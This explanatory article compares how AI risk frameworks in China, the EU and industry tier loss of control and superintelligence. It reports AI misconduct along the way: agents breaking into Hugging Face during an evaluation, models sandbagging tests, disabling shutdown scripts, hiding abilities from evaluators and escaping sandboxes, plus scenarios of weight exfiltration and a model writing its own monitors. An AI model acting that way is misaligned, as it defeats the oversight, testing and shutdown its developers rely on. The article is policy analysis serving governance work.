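# Loss of control and superintelligence as top-tier risks in national and industry AI risk frameworks

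## Risk tiers, loss of control and superintelligence explained

In an AI risk framework, a government or company ranks the dangers it expects from artificial intelligence and sets out stronger precautions for the higher ranks. Most frameworks cover large cyberattacks and AI help with biological or chemical weapons. Several also cover loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some proposals also single out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all of them.

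Each level of such a ranking is a tier, and each tier has its own safeguards or prohibitions. A developer's duties therefore depend on the tier in which a danger is placed. The developer may only have to write up its test results for a danger in the lowest tier, but may have to stop building the model for one in the highest.

### How a danger gets its tier

In this field, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, divides risk management into four parts: identifying dangers, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process.

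In rough outline, a company's staff first list the ways a model could lead to disaster and trace each path from the model to the harm (threat modelling). They judge how bad and how likely each outcome would be, then compare that judgement with limits the company set beforehand to place the model in a tier. They then apply that tier's safeguards. Much of this takes the form of "if-then" commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the developer adds tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

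Risk tiers are useful largely because their limits are set in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, which is a temptation for a company with a finished product to sell. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative later convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to work out what good tiers would look like. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) summarise the discussion in *Risk Tiers* and suggest tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". For example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable.

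A grid of severity against likelihood summarizes the idea. The tier names come from the Oxford memo, and the placement of the cells is only illustrative.

| | Rare | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky |
| **Serious harm** | Acceptable | Risky | Unacceptable |
| **Extreme harm** | Dangerous | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

An event in the bottom left cell is rare but can still outrank something that happens all the time. In an invented example, a fault with a 50% chance each year of killing ten people has an expected toll of five deaths a year. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing ten million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, which is 200 times as many. This comparison depends on the probability estimates, however. If the analysts could be wrong about the 1 in 10,000 by a factor of a thousand in either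 direction, the expected toll lies anywhere between one death and a million a year, and the event could go almost anywhere on the scale.

Caputo and colleagues use loss of control as their example of a danger whose severity is hard to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much. For such dangers, they propose tiers based on scenarios. Risk managers describe a harmful scenario in full, make its complete realisation the top tier, and use partial versions of it to define the lower tiers. Where that is impossible, Caputo and colleagues would base the tiers on what the model can do. They also want wider safety margins at higher tiers, so that a borderline system isn't placed in a tier that is too low.

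### Four things a tier can measure

Two frameworks can both use the word "high" and be grading quite different things.

Some frameworks grade the setting in which people use a system. South Korea's framework act on AI sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. The European Union's AI Act also sorts many systems by use, and Koessler and colleagues note that the boundaries between its categories are not based on the likelihood and severity of harm. On a scale like this, the same language model can be harmless in a recipe app and high-risk in a hospital. The setting does affect the risk of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues list the importance of the systems an AI is connected to, the resources it can reach, and the actions it has permission to take as factors. But a scale based only on customers' uses misses systems that are still being tested by their developers.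 The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

Company frameworks mostly grade what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as the most common approach among developers. It is appealing because testers can measure an ability more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The amount of computing power used in training is even easier to measure, but Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Ability is still an imperfect proxy for risk, because tests give a lower bound on what a model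 can do and reveal little about who will use it or what happens if the safeguards fail. Loss of control adds a further difficulty, since the ability to defeat a test is one of the abilities testers are looking for. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

A scale can also grade the damage. A harm threshold is the amount of damage, such as a number of deaths or dollars, above which an event counts as catastrophic. A risk threshold adds a probability, and older industries have had these for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, American reactor operators have to show that the risk of core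 damage stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. AI companies have few comparable figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework at 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because none of the risks in it came with a probability. As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues suggest setting a tolerable level of risk as a matter of principle, working out which AI abilities would exceed it, and relying mainly on those abilities for day-to-day decisions.

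A model's tier can also depend on its safeguards. A very capable model may sit in a low tier because the precautions around it work, and move up when they fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At the top level, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work. Grading the safeguards rewards a developer for improving them, which seems right, but it makes the tier depend heavily on evidence that they will hold. Caputo and colleagues add that if attackers can remove or get around the safeguards, an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever its developer has done.

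A framework can list loss of control as a risk category without making it a top-tier risk. A category names a kind of danger, while a tier sets how serious the danger must become to trigger a response, and what that response is. To place loss of control in the highest tier, a developer has to describe a loss of control bad enough to call for its strongest response, and then commit to that response. xAI's 2025 framework made loss of control one of two main categories, beside malicious use, but in the summary by Bengio and colleagues, the heightened safeguards are for scenarios such as large-scale violence or terrorism. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not make loss of control a main category, but its description of the highest tier for AI self-improvement included "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself".

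### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues consider control lost when nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or a group of them, any longer and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition excludes misuse, such as a cyberattack in which a criminal still controls the model. It also excludes malfunctions that an operator can easily stop, such as a chatbot that insults a customer until it is switched off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition because it is narrow, and bases an emergency plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

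Other definitions set the bar lower. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. According to Hindustan Times, a September 2026 report by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI took it to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That is close to the plain sense given at the start, and it does not require the loss to be permanent. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading a chatbot that gets around one of its own restrictions qualifies. The same event can therefore be a loss of control under one framework and a routine fault under another.

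Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control. First, the system needs the capabilities, including deceiving people, evading oversight, planning over long periods, and copying itself to other computers. Second, it needs a tendency to use them against human intentions. The usual worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, though a person could also instruct a system to undermine control. Third, its environment must provide the opportunity. In February 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, they judged that systems showed early signs of the capabilities but not at the necessary level.

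Loss of control can be sudden, as when an agent escapes from a test environment, or gradual. In a gradual case, a system's behaviour might drift while the people monitoring it pay less and less attention, until nobody is able to correct it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks gradual loss of control is more likely.

The literature also distinguishes active from passive loss of control, based on cause rather than speed. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. Loss of control is passive when people hand over important decisions, under competitive pressure or because they trust the systems, and end up unable to take them back. Passive loss would normally be gradual, but active loss can be too, if a system gathers access and permissions over months.

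Capability thresholds work best for sudden, active loss of control, because a developer can test a particular model and act on the result. If control instead erodes gradually across a whole economy, through thousands of seemingly sensible decisions to delegate tasks to AI, there may be no single model to test and no clear point at which a threshold was crossed. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to active scenarios and discuss similar passive ones partly under human autonomy.

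### AGI and superintelligence

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is slightly stricter than the common usage of "most" tasks. A widely quoted definition of superintelligence comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that wants a halt to its development. The petition describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounts that the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Experts disagree about when such a system might arrive, but CBS News found they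 broadly agree that automated AI research, in which AI develops further AI with little or no human help, would be a key step towards it.

People often discuss superintelligence and loss of control together because a system much more intelligent than its overseers would be hard to oversee. But a framework can grade loss of control without mentioning superintelligence, and there are good reasons to do so. Control depends on the relation between a system and the people responsible for it, which can fail even at modest levels of ability if the system has wide permissions and nobody is watching. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument most forcefully. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence, without any takeover, simply because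 the AI disrupts what they are trying to do. This definition covers much more than most frameworks mean by the term, but loss of control does not require superintelligence under a narrower definition either.

Another reason is that developers can already test whether a model deceives its evaluators or copies itself to a new server, but nobody has a test for whether it outperforms all humans at essentially everything. A threshold that nobody can measure until a system is well past it would be a poor trigger for safeguards.

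A framework that grades only loss of control would not cover everything that people fear from superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, warns that even if companies keep superintelligent systems obedient, those systems will obey a tiny handful of people. In that case, the danger would be the concentration of power, even though control was intact.

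### From the first company policies to Seoul

AI companies began to publish frameworks of this kind in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first, matched specific model capabilities with specific safety measures. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and their joint declaration listed "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI, alongside misuse and cybersecurity.

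At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers from several countries signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework for their most capable models, as a few companies already had, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately mitigated it. Each company could choose what to measure and set its own thresholds. As Koessler and colleagues quote it, the text allowed thresholds based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other factors, which covers all four kinds of tier.

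Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The risk scales in these frameworks vary a good deal, and outside checks on whether companies follow the frameworks remain limited. The European Union and California have begun to turn some of these practices into law, but most were still voluntary at the start of 2026.

That is unusual for a dangerous technology. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and the operator or manufacturer has to prove that it stays within that level. Caputo and colleagues accept that AI companies know their systems best, but argue that governments and public deliberation should decide how much risk society bears. The participants at Oxford agreed that the current division of labour between companies, governments and outside auditors was probably not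 the best one, but did not settle what should replace it.

Comparing one framework with another comes down to four questions:

- What does it grade: the setting, the model's abilities, the harm or the safeguards?
- What is the exact wording of the top tier, and does it cover loss of control, AGI or superintelligence?
- What does reaching that tier trigger? In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in February 2026, OpenAI's answer was to halt further development until its safeguards met a stricter standard, while NVIDIA's was a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee.
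- Who decides that a system has reached it, and can anyone outside the company overrule them?

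## China's five-level grading of AI risk

China's national scale for AI risk has five levels, from low to extremely serious. It is part of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that Chinese authorities have revised every September since 2024. They released the current version, 3.0, on 14 September 2026. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is and on where and how widely people use it. Every version of the framework includes loss of control, but this does not mean that the risk has a fixed level on the scale.

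The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published the framework. TC260 answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the strongest of the Chinese bodies that regulate AI and the internet. Alibaba, Huawei and leading Chinese laboratories and universities helped with the second version, so many of the people who would have to apply the framework also helped write it.

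### Loss of control in the three versions

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024, contained the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This takeover scenario is much narrower than some other definitions of loss of control, which include everyday failures of oversight. The scenario had no tier because the first version introduced the idea of grading AI systems but no scale for grading their risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert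 to China.

TC260 added the scale in version 2.0, on 15 September 2025, and rewrote the scenario. In the new scenario, the AI undergoes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. If a system's abilities rise slowly, testers get several chances to move it up the scale, but a sudden leap could carry it past several levels between tests.

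Version 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. A new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first and called for a control system at the critical stages of an AI system, so that people keep the final decision. It also suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer treat these passages as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks, which also covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

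The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, is loose. Version 2.0 also applies it to knowledge about weapons of mass destruction reaching terrorists, which most of the definitions in the previous section would count as misuse. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature. It distinguishes two senses in general usage. In the first, a person or machine stops working according to set rules or human wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that veers off its route is out of control in the first sense, even if its operator can still switch it off. A Chinese official who talks about preventing loss of control could therefore be referring to a faulty robot or to the end of human rule.

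Version 3.0 covers both. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that TC260 released it in Jinan at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes automated AI research without using the term. It states that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, through models and algorithms that learn, optimise and recursively improve on their own, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this will outrun human foresight and control. TC260 also promises to study common international rules for catastrophic AI risks. However, the preface treats self-improvement as a trend to watch and gives no measure of it that could trigger a safeguard.

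More practically, TC260 no longer treats loss of control only as a future scenario. It sorts risks into three families: inherent risks from defects in the technology, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. Escape from human control is still a derivative risk, but inherent risks now include models that behave in ways their developers did not expect. To finish a task, such a model might break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

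A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and, to get a more favourable result, did worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Some also broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores, which matches the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 does not name the models or the studies, so the box shows which reports it believed but adds no new evidence that these things happen. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and their safety test results harder to trust.

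The second family, application risks, has a new entry for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the addition in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from Chinese state television. Since late 2025, he says, large models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and what an agent does in a virtual space can now affect the physical world. TC260 lists misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools, and corrupted memory as ways an agent can go wrong. A separate entry describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack a computer system and does so unprompted, in serious cases causing widespread damage without warning.

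OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that the proposed remedies resemble how a company manages its staff. Under the agent appendix to 3.0, an operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its job requires, and a person approves high-risk actions. The operator revokes a retired agent's credentials and ends any of its processes still running. These measures are well suited to an agent that oversteps because it was given too much authority, but they may not be enough for a model that conceals its abilities from evaluators, since the person approving its actions may be relying on what it reports.

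### How the grading works

Grading starts from the list of risks. The grader identifies which ones a system poses, then assesses it on three dimensions:

- **Application scenario:** what people use the system for, and what depends on it.
- **Level of intelligence:** how capable the system is.
- **Application scale:** how widely people use it.

The result is one of five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The last step is to match the countermeasures to the level. Version 3.0 keeps the three dimensions, but the Chinese wording presents them as examples, which leaves room for others. OhmyNews lists the five levels among the new features of version 3.0, but SESEC had already described them in version 2.0.

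Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters meant it to be general so that each sector's regulators could adapt it. A health regulator and a transport regulator could use the same five levels but write quite different rules for what belongs in each level.

To see how the dimensions work, suppose a power company uses an AI agent to reroute electricity after faults in a province of 40 million people. The table compares this agent with the same model in a small museum's translation app, and with a stronger model that its developer is still testing.

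| | Power-grid agent | Museum translation app | Stronger model in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Application scenario** | Electricity supply, where a mistake could black out hospitals | Information for visitors | A closed test environment |
| **Level of intelligence** | High: it plans and carries out repairs over several hours | The same model, though the app uses little of its ability | Higher than the other two |
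| **Application scale** | 40 million people | A few hundred visitors a day | A few dozen researchers |

The power-grid agent is high on all three dimensions and should rate well above the middle of the scale. The museum app is probably a low or moderate risk, even though it runs on the same model.

The third system is hard to grade because it scores low on use and scale but very high on intelligence. A grader who averages the three scores might call it a moderate risk, while one who goes by the worst score would put it near the top. SESEC's summary gives no rule for combining them. For loss of control, this is probably the most important gap in what is known about the scheme, because two of the three dimensions measure deployment. A model in testing has hardly any, yet the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The framework does cover models in development, since 3.0 has a separate chapter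 of safety guidelines for research and development.

Scale is also hard to measure because Chinese companies promote open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The developer can't know how many people use such a model or for what, so a level assigned at release may soon be out of date. TC260 notes that users can remove or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer has no way to repair every copy. A company can use a one-click shutdown to stop a service on its own servers, but not copies running on other people's.

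It is harder to establish which risks belong in the top levels than how the grading works. The criteria are in the framework's Appendix 1, on grading principles. SESEC reports the names of the levels, and Sheehan and Singer report the three dimensions, but neither account reproduces the wording that separates a major risk from an extremely serious one, or describes a prohibition attached to either. Those accounts therefore cannot settle whether the appendix places AGI without adequate safeguards, or uncontrolled superintelligence, at the top, and the label "extremely serious" is not enough to infer it. The preface and governing principles of 3.0 mention neither AGI nor superintelligence, but they do refer to catastrophic risks, recursive self-improvement and dangers to human survival. These would be natural candidates for the highest level, but being mentioned there does not make them grading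 criteria.

### From guidance to duties

Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version a governance "toolbox", and the CAC's announcement of the second described it as a technical document. Wen also calls version 3.0 guidance, but adds that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Following it may also increase customers' trust in a company. Supervision is the stronger incentive, since Chinese AI companies have good reason to care how the CAC will judge them.

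The framework becomes binding in stages. TC260 turns parts of it into national standards, sector regulators turn those into detailed rules, and companies grade their own systems accordingly. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to convert its version into binding standards much faster. There is some evidence for this. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, and by that October some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Labelling is a relatively easy case, though, because it is much simpler to check whether a video carries a label than whether a model is hiding its abilities.

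Ten days after the release of 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for the grading itself. SESEC gives its title as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the standard will centre on uses of AI. If so, it may do little to resolve the problem of a powerful model that nobody outside the laboratory is using yet.

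Rules for agents have advanced further. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued a policy on the use and development of agents. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should be told about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. "Requires" may be too strong, since Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a commentary for companies that have to comply, classes the text as a policy document, though one that sets minimum safety requirements and a graded system of governance. OhmyNews reports that China has also published a standard for agent identities.

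Regulators have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the founder of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its content will show how much of the framework's approach to loss of control becomes legally binding. A requirement to log what agents do would be useful but modest. A requirement to keep an agent offline until it passes a containment test would create a full risk tier, meaning a risk level with a required safeguard.

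The grading depends on tests that can tell one level from another. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, cites Li Yangchun, a researcher at an institute for cyberspace studies, who describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledges that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still has to be put in place. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

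Chinese developers also have a non-government scale, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It sets thresholds as red and yellow lines rather than five levels.

### Extinction risk or governable risk

Observers disagree about whether Beijing sees loss of control as a threat to human existence or as one more hazard to manage. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour. CNA reports that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as "a powerful but governable technology", with risks that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain.

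The documents support Hong insofar as officials acknowledge the possibility. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website said that the principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against dangers to human survival, and described a scenario of AI "breaking loose". In China Daily (2025), a researcher named Wang said that version 2.0 brought humanity's long-term survival into the scope of AI safety governance. Version 3.0 promises timely action against risks to human survival, which it lists next to risks to national security and the public interest. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and notes that prominent figures from China's AI community later signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Some of these people have helped to shape government policy.

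The argument for CNA's reading is based on the framework's priorities. In 3.0, the first task is to promote innovation, with safety as a condition. The list of risks is also very broad, including biased training data, emotional dependence on robots, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in 2.0. They noted that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules until then, and they expected that to continue. Loss of control has gained space in the guidance with each version, but the binding rules have mostly been about other issues.

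These readings can be reconciled. The official view seems to be roughly that uncontrolled AI might end human civilisation, but that good engineering and firm regulation will prevent it. If so, the disagreement with the more worried American researchers is about whether the safeguards would hold against a system much more capable than its operators. The framework's governing principles state that AI must always remain under human control and leave it to standards and tests to ensure this, but they contain no argument that the safeguards would hold. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and prioritise them.

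Senior officials have made similar statements. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. In August the British AI Security Institute had found that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed one of the institute's sandboxes.

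Chinese officials were sympathetic to the warnings but not to American proposals for a slowdown. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called in September for more moderate development of frontier AI, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily described the call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The Global Times, another state outlet, called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at holding China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day he called for safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

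Apart from the rhetoric, Beijing's response to the American proposals contains a fair objection. If three American companies agreed to slow down among themselves, the agreement would not bind any Chinese developer, and China would have had no part in setting its terms. But this objection is about who decides and does not address whether a slowdown would make loss of control less likely. Beijing would also have a commercial reason to reject the idea even if its officials were privately convinced of the danger, because it has been pushing since early 2026 to bring AI into every industry. Its response is therefore weak evidence of what it thinks about extinction.

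China's treatment of its own companies is somewhat better evidence. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules for generative AI, and several released major products once the rules took effect that August. So Beijing will accept a delay when it thinks regulation has fallen behind. But this delay was in public releases and had little to do with loss of control, so it doesn't show that the government would stop a company from training or testing a more powerful model.

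## The European Union's Code of Practice

Unlike China, the European Union has no single scale for rating loss of control. One part of its 2024 AI Act grades uses of AI, and another, which covers loss of control, puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The July 2025 Code of Practice for these developers names loss of control as one of four risks that every developer covered by its safety chapter must assess and divide into tiers. Each developer defines its own tiers and decides how high to set them.

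### The Act's two layers

The Act's better-known layer sorts uses of AI into four levels. The Act bans a small number of practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and lighter disclosure duties for systems such as chatbots. Most other uses carry no new obligations. The level depends on the use, regardless of whether the underlying model could evade its developer's oversight.

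The other layer covers the models themselves, specifically general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities". The full definition, quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, adds that the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. In practice, the first test is the computing power used in training. The current threshold is more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

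Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the extra duties of developers above that line. They must test their models, including by trying to make them fail, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. These duties still apply when a model is released under an open licence.

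CSET found the Act vague about what this means in practice, and the Code is meant to supply the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the only one of its three chapters that deals with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although Samwald and colleagues note that following it is not conclusive evidence. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

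In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed the text would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to keep the regime focused on the frontier.

### What the Code means by loss of control

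The chapter has four "specified systemic risks":

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and materials
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and a model creating or improving other AI systems by itself.

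The Code's definition of loss of control is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even though Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the Code's working groups. The report counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Under the Code, a developer has lost control once it can no longer reliably correct a model, even if it could still shut the model down. That seems sensible for a risk that developers are supposed to catch early. The Code's definition is narrower in another respect, because it refers to control over a particular model and so fits passive loss of control poorly.

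Developers have to look at evidence of a model's abilities, tendencies and opportunities, which roughly match the three conditions for severe loss of control in Bengio's report. The Code lists 14 abilities, of which the most relevant here are evading human oversight, planning over long periods, self-replication, automating AI research, and recognising evaluations. The ten tendencies, which the Code calls propensities, include misalignment, harmful resistance to having one's goals changed, colluding with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the law. Opportunity includes the tools and computing power a model has access to and how closely people supervise it.

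The chapter does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It comes closest by including self-improvement and automated AI research among the abilities. It lists concentration of power, the danger that remains if a superintelligent system obeys a handful of people, only as an example of a further risk that developers should consider.

### From a risk to a decision

A signatory starts by listing the systemic risks that its model could pose, then adds any of the four specified risks that are missing. Loss of control is one of the four, so a signatory must include it even if it finds the idea far-fetched.

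The signatory then writes scenarios of how each harm could come about. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, has drafted a sample of the document a signatory has to produce, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In one of its scenarios, an AI system finds weaknesses in the computers that host it and copies out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Copies of the model could then run elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. In another, an AI company lets a model automate its research while the model also writes most of the software meant to monitor it.

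Once it has the scenarios, the developer tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The tests must minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The developer can express the estimates as probabilities or sums of money, or use labels such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code is much less strict about the form of these estimates than the rules for nuclear power or aviation.

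The Code also requires developers to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities. Developers may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk to these definitions. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when it expects a model to reach that tier. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. Developers may use a different kind of criterion for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable, but they must always use tiers for the four specified risks, which include loss of control.

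The Code requires developers to define risk tiers by a model's abilities but lets them choose whether to include its tendencies. Suppose one model could disable its monitoring software but has never tried to, and a slightly weaker one tries at every opportunity and sometimes succeeds. The drawback of a scale based on ability alone is that it would rank the first model as more dangerous. Developers must still test for such tendencies and consider them in their final decision, but these tendencies need not move a model up a tier.

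The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and justifies its decision. The risk may be acceptable even if the model has reached a tier, provided the safeguards are good enough. The decision also has to include a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model's abilities improve later, or somebody (or the model) gets around the safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a tier begins when a model can complete projects that would take an expert 40 hours, and the tests put the model at 32 hours. If the developer's past tests have understated its models' abilities by a fifth, the true figure could be 40, and the developer should treat the tier as reached.

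Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment and, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it. These consequences are as strong as those in most frameworks, and they apply equally to loss of control and biological weapons.

The Code is weaker on timing. It requires a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market, but during development lighter, often automated tests can be enough. This makes some sense for biological weapons, since the public can't misuse a model it can't access. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a model can escape from its developer without ever being on sale.

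### A loss-of-control tier written out

The Code has no ready-made tiers, but METR's sample shows what one might look like. It has two tiers for loss of control. One concerns automated AI research, because a model that speeds up AI development could start a cycle of improvement too fast for oversight to keep up. METR revised this tier between the August and November 2025 versions.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
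|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning projects the model can complete half the time** | Those that take an expert 8 hours or more | Those that take an expert 40 hours or more |
| **Alternative trigger** | More than doubles the speed of researchers' work | The same |
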